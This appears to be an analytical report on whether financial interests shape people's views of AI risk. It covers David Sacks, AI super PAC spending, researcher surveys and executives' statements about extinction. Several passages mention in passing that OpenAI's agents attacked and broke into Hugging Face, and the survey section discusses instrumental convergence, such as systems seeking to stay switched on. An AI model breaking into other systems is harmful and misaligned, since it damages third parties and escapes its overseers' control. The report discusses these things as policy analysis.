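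The size of the delay matters more than either analogy. Sacks has put America's lead over China at six to nine months. Suppose the lead is seven months and a regulator takes two months to test each model. If developers keep working during the tests, American products would reach the market two months later, and the lead in released products would fall to five months and stay there. It would keep shrinking only if the tests took longer and longer. An understaffed agency could cause that, so Sacks's argument supports giving the agency enough staff and a deadline more strongly than it supports having no agency.

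He wrote that Amodei thinks advanced AI "too powerful to distribute" whereas he thinks it "too powerful to centralize". Concentrated power is a serious danger, but he is conceding that the technology is extremely powerful, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of it is a panic. He also treats testing as centralisation, although a government can inspect every car without owning them all.

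### After the White House

An official confirmed on 26 March 2026 that Sacks had left the post after using his 130 days, which were nonconsecutive (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Senator Warren's office (2025) had asked the previous September whether he was already over the limit.

Sacks kept a role advising Trump, who made him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its first 13 members included Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen. Almost all of them were current or former technology chief executives, and hardly any were university scientists (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*).

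Sacks's statements became more combative after he left the White House, though not more extreme in substance. In June he told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, that AI had become "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe used to justify government intervention with "very little evidence to support it". The comparison is odd for his purpose, since the evidence for climate change is overwhelming and the companies that disputed it had a financial stake in doing so. In the same interview he described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". He said he was open to evidence, and his own description of Mythos is evidence of danger.

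The week before, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before release. The administration had therefore begun to treat unreleased models as a security concern soon after Sacks left his post.

In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the risks, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was turning into a panic and that developers were responsible for safety (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack partly supports his view about developers. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold while it added controls, but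 it did so after its models had broken into another company. It is also strange to leave safety to developers while accusing one of the most prominent of manipulating the public.

The reversal test is inconclusive for Sacks. He sold his largest AI holdings in 2025 and gave up his government post in 2026, and his views did not soften after either change, which is some evidence that he believes what he says. But he kept hundreds of smaller stakes and his venture firm throughout, so he always had a financial interest in light regulation. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks on AI, told NPR that Sacks's judgment was a "bigger problem" for him than the conflicts of interest.

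### One rulebook or none

Sacks's main legislative goal was federal preemption of state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that Sacks had helped shape. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and other pressure.

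OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the measure, according to Michigan Public. Andreessen called a patchwork of fifty sets of rules "a startup killer". Companies do save money when they follow one set of rules, and a model trained in one state is used in all of them. By the end of 2025 the states had passed more than 100 AI laws, but most dealt with deepfakes or required companies to disclose how their systems work, rather than addressing catastrophes.

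The patchwork argument supports a single standard, whether strict or weak. Congress could override the states with a law as demanding as SB 1047, and a start-up would still have only one rulebook to read. Sacks has called for one rulebook while rejecting anything like the FDA, which approves medicines, or a DMV. The December order also targeted state laws before a federal law existed to replace them. Someone who cared only about consistency would have wanted the replacement first. Supporters could answer that Congress rarely acts quickly and that harmful state laws would take effect in the meantime, but that is an objection to the content of the laws rather than their number.

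### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100m. It wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25m each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25m in 2025 and committed another $25m for 2026. If the Brockmans paid the second $25m in full, the four donors gave about $100m in total.

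Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, a crypto-funded super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building up a large fund, then using it to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward allies in both parties. Leading the Future therefore had one arm for Democratic races and another, American Mission, for Republican ones. In late 2025 a sister organisation, Build American AI, announced a $10m advertising campaign for a national framework.

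The election advertisements mostly avoided AI. In Texas, for example, the network promoted the Republican Chris Gober as an ally of Trump. Industry super PACs commonly advertise on whatever subject is most likely to sway voters. The choice also suggests that the network's consultants did not expect the dismissive view of AI risk to win votes.

Meta, whose chief executive had also become one of the president's science advisers, set up its own super PACs. It planned to spend $65m, mainly on state elections, which mattered to the company because states had passed most of the AI laws.

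Sacks also had a connection to election money. AllMind's *Inside David Sacks' new role shaping Trump's AI agenda* links him to Innovation Council Action, a new group with a reported $100m that supports the president's AI policy. That figure is the size of the group, so it can't be added to the sums that AI groups spent on candidates.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The network chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly with a degree in computer science, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the largest AI developers. He was running for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan. When the network announced its campaign in November 2025, its leaders complained that his bill would slow American progress and help China.

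The network's Democratic arm made a different complaint to voters, running advertisements about Bores's former job at Palantir. Palantir is a data analysis company that sells software to ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, which was deeply unpopular with Democratic voters in Manhattan. Bores answered that he had left the company because of its work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who donated to the network, had co-founded Palantir.

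An advertisement like this is a fairly clear example of a strategic statement. The donors opposed Bores because of an AI law, and there is little reason to think they objected to his work at Palantir. This does not mean they were insincere about AI, only that they did not need to mention it.

Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, outspent Leading the Future in Bores's race. By Stan's figures, it spent about $15m supporting him, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m opposing him. Bores used the attacks to present himself as the candidate AI billionaires feared.

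He lost the June primary anyway, finishing second to Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member who had once worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future thus kept an author of a safety law out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned for AI safety rules. The group may have cared more about warning other legislators, who now knew that sponsoring such a bill could bring $8m of hostile advertising as well as $15m of help.

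One primary cannot show how much the advertisements mattered. Lasher had strong local connections, and Bores might have lost even without AI money on either side.

### Why the totals differ

Reports of AI's election spending range from about $50m to $250m, mostly because they count different things:

| Sum | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250m | Super PACs funded by the crypto and AI industries | White |
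| $79m | AI super PACs only, in 68 congressional races | Stan |
| $50.7m | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| $21.3m | The same two networks, for or against Bores | Sledge |

The largest figure comes from Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending. About $170m of that total is crypto money (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*), which leaves roughly $80m for AI. That agrees with the second row, which also comes from her tracker.

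Stan's figures for spending by the two sides in the Bores race add up to about $23m, while Sledge's total is $21.3m. Rounding may explain some of the difference, and the two counts may include different allied committees. By either count, the race accounted for more than a quarter of what AI super PACs spent on Congress.

None of these totals includes all the money. A count of spending on congressional races leaves out Meta's state spending and the $40m that Anthropic gave, in two equal donations, to Public First Action, a non-profit associated with the Public First network. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the organisation from spending the money on elections. But if Anthropic's money pays for an allied non-profit's staff and policy campaigns, other donors can direct more of theirs to candidates. Amodei also gave $1m of his own money to the super PAC network.

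### What happened in November

After the New York primary, both networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and the prospect of losing jobs to AI.

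Leading the Future spent about $10m on the general election, mostly on safe seats. It lost all three competitive races it entered. The most expensive was for the Senate in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8m on the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. The network finished with just over $20m in the bank.

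Industry super PACs tend to report such results as an overall win rate. White gives the example of Fairshake, whose spokesman cited victories in 86 of 93 races. Fairshake won every race in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half its money went to the losing side. AI super PACs similarly lost no safe races, but most of their money in competitive races went to the losing side. A candidate who was certain to win may still be grateful for a donation, so this spending can buy access, but such a win is not evidence that voters agreed with the donors.

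White found little sign of defeat in the industries' own accounts. Sam Altman had been franker in October, when he said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First supported. Republicans did badly in general that night, so the results reflect views of the parties more than views of AI safety laws. The ballot measures are better evidence of public hostility to the industry, though people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or electricity use without fearing the models it runs.

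### What a $25m donation reveals

A donation shows roughly how much a political outcome is worth to the donor. Suppose that $25m raises the chance of federal preemption by two percentage points (an invented figure). A donor who cared only about money would break even if preemption were worth

$25m ÷ 0.02 = $1.25bn

to him. For the founders of a firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, that is not an absurd sum. If he thought his money would change the odds by less, preemption would have to be worth more.

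The calculation does not set a firm lower limit on the financial stake, because people also give to causes they believe in. Andreessen and Horowitz say that regulation threatens American technology as a whole, and they may well have donated partly for that reason. The size of the gift cannot distinguish the two motives, since a sincere believer and a calculating investor could give the same amount.

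A donation is even weaker evidence of what the donor thinks about AI risk. In the earlier example of a fund that owned part of an AI company, the partners earned more without a safety rule unless the chance of disaster was above 12.5%. An investor who privately put that chance at 5% would have the same financial reason to fight the rule as one who put it at zero. Either could donate to Leading the Future and tell an interviewer that the danger was science fiction. Anthropic's $40m is ambiguous in the same way, because a company might spend that much to support rules it thinks humanity needs or rules that suit its business.

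## What surveys and disclosure studies show about stakes and views

Surveys of researchers, executives and entrepreneurs allow readers to try the comparison test on whole groups.

The largest survey of AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 randomly chosen researchers who had recently written AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review). It analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires, equal to 4.3% of those invited. The 7.6% response rate it reports counts everyone who started the survey. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

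### Researchers in firms and in universities

Researchers in firms agreed more often than other researchers that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as would be expected if working for a company with a stake in AI made people less worried. But researchers can agree with that statement without dismissing the danger. For example, a researcher may think the public worries too much about chatbots and privacy but still fear an AI-assisted cyberattack.

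The sectors gave similar answers to several other questions, including whether most people understand the potential risks of AI and whether computer scientists understand them best. The question about training data is a better test of self-interest, because a strict rule would cost AI companies a great deal. In industry, 43% of researchers said companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train on text or images, compared with 47% in universities, a difference that was not statistically significant.

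The team also asked respondents what worried them most about AI. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype (7% against 4%) and lost jobs (9% against 7%), neither of which reflects well on their employers. Almost no researchers in firms named environmental damage, compared with 2% in universities.

Two-thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Venture firms had fought a legal version of that principle in SB 1047. Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, so Meta and Mistral's position has wide support among people with no financial stake in either company. University researchers have their own reason to favor open models, though, because they can study them.

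Everyone in the survey had published AI research, so expertise was roughly constant, though people in firms may have seen stronger models than their university colleagues. Each person answered only once, so the survey cannot separate the effect of a commercial stake from that of prior ideology. Companies also have some influence on universities. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

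### Why so few put extinction first

Only 3.4% of answers about respondents' main worry mentioned existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. A separate 4.0% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) were more common. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. Most respondents worked in universities, so company salaries cannot be the only reason so few researchers put existential risk first.

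The 3% figure does less to correct the AI safety field's focus on long-term risks than O'Donovan and colleagues suggest, because respondents could name only one main worry. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction could reasonably name misinformation.

In a 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave probabilities instead. About 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). The two results are compatible, but each team chose a question that suited its interests. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that an organisation concerned with existential risk ran the 2023 survey, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also suggested an alarmist bias. The UCL team wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that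 already worry the public.

Results also depend on whom researchers ask. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, who considered AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology. People who doubt that AI is dangerous seldom specialize in AI risk, so selection affects this group as much as it affects venture investors.

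In the UCL survey, what respondents expected of the technology predicted fear of losing control of AI better than where they worked did. Of all respondents, 51% thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. About 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed worried more about hype (10% against 2%). But respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful AI can make people both more afraid and more eager.

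The survey answers are old for such a fast-moving field. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that they predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also predate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The comparison between sectors may be less outdated than the 3% figure.

### Is the cause ignorance?

Field's own survey of 111 AI experts suggests a different explanation. Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then gave their opinions on AI risk. Those least familiar with the safety ideas tended to be the least worried about AI risk.

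In Field's survey, 63% of experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The survey also covered scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

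These gaps are suggestive, but the overall relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means one answer can account for about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23 squared).

Worry may also lead to knowledge rather than result from it, since a researcher who fears AI has a reason to read about AI safety. Field tried to address this by giving each respondent one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of dismissive views, the warnings should perhaps have had more effect. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past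 that stage.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme. The programme funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it. These researchers knew the vocabulary from their work, so they probably account for part of the link between knowledge and concern.

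Field also reported average agreement by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

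People in industry were more dismissive than academics on the first two statements and less dismissive on the last two. The averages are consistent with a sample of only about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers. With so few people, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.3 or 0.4 points between industry and academia. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else on the first statement is much too large to be explained by chance, but safety researchers differ from the others in knowledge, career and prior convictions, and the study cannot show which of these matters.

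Ignorance could still explain why an average machine learning researcher gives little thought to losing control of AI, but it doesn't explain the best-known dismissals well. Yann LeCun, for example, has heard the argument about instrumental convergence from Stuart Russell and rejects it.

Interviews with AI researchers are also hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial stakes alone explain dismissive views. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about AI systems that automate AI research and so help to build their own successors. Every interviewee from a leading AI company took the possibility seriously, and they described regular internal discussions that their leaders encouraged. Many academics had given it little thought. One interviewee called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and another suggested that researchers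 could lose their funding for raising the subject at a university.

A stake in AI does not always make people play down its power, since the company researchers were not the sceptics. They may have been closer to the evidence, but they also work for companies that profit when people believe AI will become very powerful. And people can take a scenario seriously without fearing it. The interviews cannot separate these influences, but they do show that academics may have financial reasons of their own for what they say.

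### Expecting benefits is not denying danger

Journalists sometimes use polls of business leaders as evidence that people with money in AI do not see its risks. Quartz reported that in autumn 2025, Just Capital, an American non-profit that studies what the public expects of companies, found that 93% of corporate leaders and 80% of investors expected AI to be a net positive for society over the next five years. Only 58% of the public agreed.

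An executive could honestly answer "net positive" to this question and still fear AI. He might think there is a 95% chance that AI will make society richer and healthier by 2030 and a 5% chance that it will cause a disaster, and find that danger unacceptable. He might also expect the disaster to come after 2030.

Many people expect both benefits and harms from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, who classed 41% of the scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In a King's College London survey, 48% of British employers thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it destroys, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 64% of the employers worried about the economic effects of job losses, almost as many as the 69% of workers who did.

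Just Capital's respondents did not dismiss risk either. Majorities of investors, executives and the public named safety and security among their top priorities. Investors and the public wanted companies to spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, while most executives planned to spend between 1% and 5%. For a company that spends $100m on AI, the first group's preference means more than $5m for safety, and the executives' plans mean $1m to $5m. Investors agreed with the public even though they would ultimately bear the cost through lower profits.

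The samples were small. Just Capital (2025) surveyed 98 institutional investors and analysts, 111 executives and just over 2,000 American adults. With 98 people, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. The investors' figure rose to 94% in the next survey, according to a column by Stephanie Mehta, and Just Capital (2026) reported that it was down to 76% in April 2026. Investors probably did not change their minds that much in a few months.

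The share of the public that was optimistic rose from 58% to 66% and then 70%, but the first rise may partly reflect a change in who was surveyed. Just Capital (2026) warned that its second survey left out people who neither use AI nor care about it, about 28% of the original population.

The Just Capital poll is a poor guide to how a financial stake affects opinion. Most executives run companies that buy AI rather than build it, and institutional investors spread their holdings across many industries. Both groups are also richer than the average American and probably know more about AI. The 35-point gap between executives and the public could come from any of these differences, and Just Capital did not design the poll to separate them.

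### Disliking rules before having anything to lose

The best evidence on selection comes from a study that is not about AI. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra asked why technology entrepreneurs oppose regulation. In February 2017 they surveyed founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 4,245 people they contacted, 691 replied, and the researchers kept the 603 who were US citizens or residents, most of them millionaires. For comparison, they also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

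The entrepreneurs were not simply protecting their wallets. About three-quarters had voted for or supported Hillary Clinton, and 76% favoured higher taxes on incomes above $250,000. On regulation, however, they resembled Republican donors. Asked to choose between four combinations of policies, 60% of them said the government should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes but should not regulate business tightly. No other group of adults came close:

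| Group | Tax the wealthy, but do not regulate tightly |
|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 60% |
| Stanford computer science students | 57% |
| Stanford biology students | 39% |
| Democrats in the public | 36% |
| Democratic donors | 35% |
| Millionaires in the public | 30% |
| Republican donors | 21% |

In an experiment to see whether entrepreneurs' views extended beyond their own industry, researchers asked a randomly chosen half of respondents whether Uber was being fair when it raised fares at busy times. They asked the other half whether florists were being fair when they raised prices on holidays. Among the entrepreneurs, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists. Most members of the public thought the florists were unfair, including 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Founders who object to rules for florists could also oppose AI rules without owning shares in an AI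 company.

The entrepreneurs were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies. The gap was no wider for technology products such as drones and self-driving cars, though self-interest should have made it wider.

The students Broockman and colleagues surveyed in 2018 had no companies to protect. Yet those studying computer science already answered much like the founders, while biology students at the same university did not. Selection would produce this pattern even if nobody had changed their views for money.

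Selection does not explain everything in the data. 74% of the entrepreneurs wanted less influence for trade unions, which limit how freely employers can hire and fire, while the computer science students' views on unions resembled those of other Democrats. Opinion on this issue evidently hardened after university. Broockman and colleagues suggest that students have too little experience of unions to have formed the founders' view. Self-interest could also be the reason, because founders have payrolls and students do not.

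This study separates stake from prior ideology better than the others do, though not completely. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the differences. Students may already be thinking of their future wealth, although that would not explain why they want to tax it. The study also did not measure what anyone knew about the industries, so it offers little evidence about expertise.

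Opposing regulation is also different from denying danger. A person who expects most rules to do harm will probably want more evidence of a danger before accepting a rule against it, and may come to treat weak evidence as no evidence. A long-standing distrust of government could therefore lead to a dismissive view of AI risk, but Broockman and colleagues did not test this. Their 2017 sample also consists mainly of Democratic-leaning founders, who may differ from venture investors such as David Sacks.

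### Who brings evidence to regulators

The 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong measures. It left out five authors' ties to companies, including Meta, Databricks, Together AI, Anyscale and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs.

Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for the other twelve authors, so an expert could evidently support the article's argument without owning part of an AI company. One article cannot show how common the omission is, and Casper and colleagues did not test whether the five authors' interests changed its recommendations.

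Casper and colleagues also objected to the article's content. It set four goals, including a list of the ways AI could cause harm and a plan for responding in different circumstances. They found these goals easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to know when researchers had met them. A government that waited for such goals to be met could wait indefinitely, whether or not the article was meant to cause delay.

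*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined how much evidence companies supply to federal agencies in the United States, which ask for written comments before they issue rules. The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. After they removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, 2,664 remained, of which 709 came from businesses. They used a language model to find every source cited in the comments and checked samples of the results by hand.

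Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than every other kind of organisation, though more than private individuals. For a comment of typical length, the researchers' statistical model predicts about four citations from a business and between nine and ten from a university. Campaign groups and other civil society organisations cited about as much as universities. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

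Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited over three times as many legal sources as the businesses did. Some companies may therefore leave the detailed argument to their associations, and counting only company comments would leave that argument out.

The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and others in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had in public health consultations. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and these included more civil society groups than businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. This is a minor failing in AI, where much important work first appears as a preprint.

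Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical information, at least through public comments. They also think the lack of citations conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. Andreessen Horowitz's black-box claim is a good example of this, although the firm did not address it to an agency.

But a citation count is a crude measure of evidence. A company may know more about its own models than has been published, and AI developers often publish technical reports on their websites, which the researchers could not tell apart from advertising. A commenter can also cite thirty papers and misread them all.

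The study controls for the length of a comment and for organisations that commented repeatedly. The researchers did not measure the writers' expertise or politics, or record whether a comment supported or opposed regulation. The businesses were of every kind, and some may have wanted strict rules for AI. The study therefore cannot show whether companies that dismiss the danger offer less evidence than companies that warn of it.

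## Whether AI warnings serve financial interests too, and who speaks against their own

People who dismiss AI risk often accuse those who warn about it of self-interest. Jensen Huang spoke of "ulterior reasons", and David Sacks spoke of fear-mongering. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

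Warnings about AI plausibly serve the financial interests of the companies that issue them. A company that warns that its model could bring down a power grid is also telling customers how capable the model is. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, which could write a passable news story, for fear of misuse, and the program got worldwide publicity. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Fear can also attract money and staff. Elon Musk helped to fund OpenAI at its start because he feared what Google might do with AI. Frightened legislators may also pass rules that are too expensive for a rich company's small rivals to meet. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI could have afforded to comply more easily than almost any other company.

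Some people who say AI warnings serve financial interests have no shares to protect. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes researchers who study present harms such as discrimination. Many of them think talk of extinction distracts regulators from those harms and makes it easier for the companies responsible to recruit.

Messer (2026), who has a stake of his own as co-founder of an AI company, argues in *The death of humanity* that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous" because it makes them important. He says they first predicted mass unemployment, then switched to extinction in late 2023 when the jobs did not disappear. His employment figures are a fair reply to anyone who expected mass unemployment by now, but his dates are wrong. The open letter calling for a pause in AI development came out in March 2023, and Altman was writing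 about extinction in 2015.

If fear sells, a developer's warning is no longer a warning against interest and deserves less weight. Suppose a developer would warn with probability 0.8 if AI is dangerous and 0.6 if it is safe. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones for investors.) A reader who starts with a 10% belief in danger should then move to:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.08 ÷ 0.62 = 13%

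The same reader would have moved to 25% after a warning from the investor in the earlier example, who rarely gives one. How far a company's warning should move the reader therefore depends heavily on how readily companies would warn about a safe technology.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, supplied the theory behind the charge. He had once reviewed proposed regulations for the government, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them.

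Yandle illustrates his theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists* with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they object to drinking, which gives politicians a respectable reason to pass it. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because they make money when their competitors close for the day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called it a "perhaps novel but crude theory", though by then other scholars had used it to explain subjects ranging from antitrust law to the NAFTA trade agreement.

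Marc Andreessen's version uses Prohibition instead of Sunday closing laws and counts people paid to raise alarm about AI among the bootleggers. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the comparison on his firm's podcast. In his essay for a16z, he adds that the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to break up the too-big-to-fail banks, which are now much larger. He then concedes that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and that their arguments need an answer on the merits.

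Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" model can't be used to determine whether a danger is real. In his example, alcohol does a great deal of harm regardless of who profits from the closing laws. The model also fits some of Andreessen's targets badly. A bootlegger profits by continuing to sell what others may not. A safety researcher living on a grant gains from public alarm, but has no product that the rule would make scarcer. A developer of closed AI models fits better if the rule restricts open ones, because its product then has fewer competitors.

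Yandle also wrote that regulation is "relief for some and a burden for others", and that the same is true of removing it. The investors Andreessen leaves out of his comparison can therefore be bootleggers too, and a university researcher who needs open models for her work would be their Baptist.

The model predicts that incumbents will support the rule, and outsiders can check whether they do. Most incumbents opposed SB 1047.

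### What chief executives say about extinction

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared technology leaders' statements about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all had done well since ChatGPT's release. If fear were good for business, one would expect their leaders to have been spreading it.

Of seven technology executives, only Musk said outright that AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that matches people at most mental work. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, thought AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google acknowledged that humanity might lose control of the technology. Mark Zuckerberg and Huang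 were dismissive. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that AI could lead to human extinction.

The division was much the same two years later. Zuckerberg had shifted slightly and now listed loss of control among the risks, while Huang now put the risk at zero percent. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the whole internet.

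Lovely's comparison is good evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole promotes fear for profit, but weaker evidence about specialised AI developers. Microsoft and Apple already had customers, cash and the attention of regulators, so they had less to gain from alarming the public than a young company that needed to be noticed. The split also follows what the companies sell. Most of the warnings come from developers that charge for access to closed models, and many of the firmest denials come from people who sell chips or publish open weights.

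The same split would appear if people chose where to work based on views they already held. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and a number of people who feared AI decided it was best to build it themselves, more carefully than others would. That reasoning may be wrong, and it's certainly convenient, but these people were often worried about AI before they owned shares in an AI company.

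### Altman's statements as OpenAI grew

Altman has changed his emphasis more than any other leader. The company values below come from funding rounds or share sales around the same time.

| Date | What Altman said or did | Approximate value of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence | Not yet founded |
| May 2023 | Signed a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war | Just under $30bn |
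| November 2023 | Said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct" | $86bn |
| September 2024 | Published an essay on AI's future that did not mention extinction | $157bn |
| May 2025 | Told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" | $300bn |
| September 2026 | Endorsed Amodei's proposed slowdown | More than $500bn |

Up to 2025 he talked less about extinction as the company became more valuable. Financial interests could explain this, since fear may have helped OpenAI attract donors and researchers when it was small, then become a liability once it had customers to reassure and regulators to hold off. The trend doesn't fit the simpler theory that warnings of doom are marketing, because he had far more to sell in 2024 than in 2015.

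The subtler theory is right only if Altman's early fear was at least partly for show, and there is little evidence that it was. He published his first warning ten months before OpenAI existed. In June 2015 he joked that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, which a careful marketer would be unlikely to say. In a private email to Musk that May, he doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first. People are usually more candid in private messages than in speeches, but Musk was rich, already feared AI and later gave OpenAI money, so the email is imperfect evidence of what Altman believed.

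He may also have sincerely become less worried as chatbots turned out to be fairly obedient. That would be a poor reason for confidence, because a chatbot's good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system capable of outwitting its supervisors would behave. His endorsement of a slowdown in 2026 does not fit this pattern. It came after OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so new evidence could explain it. He also gave up little by endorsing it, since the proposal depended on everyone else slowing down as well.

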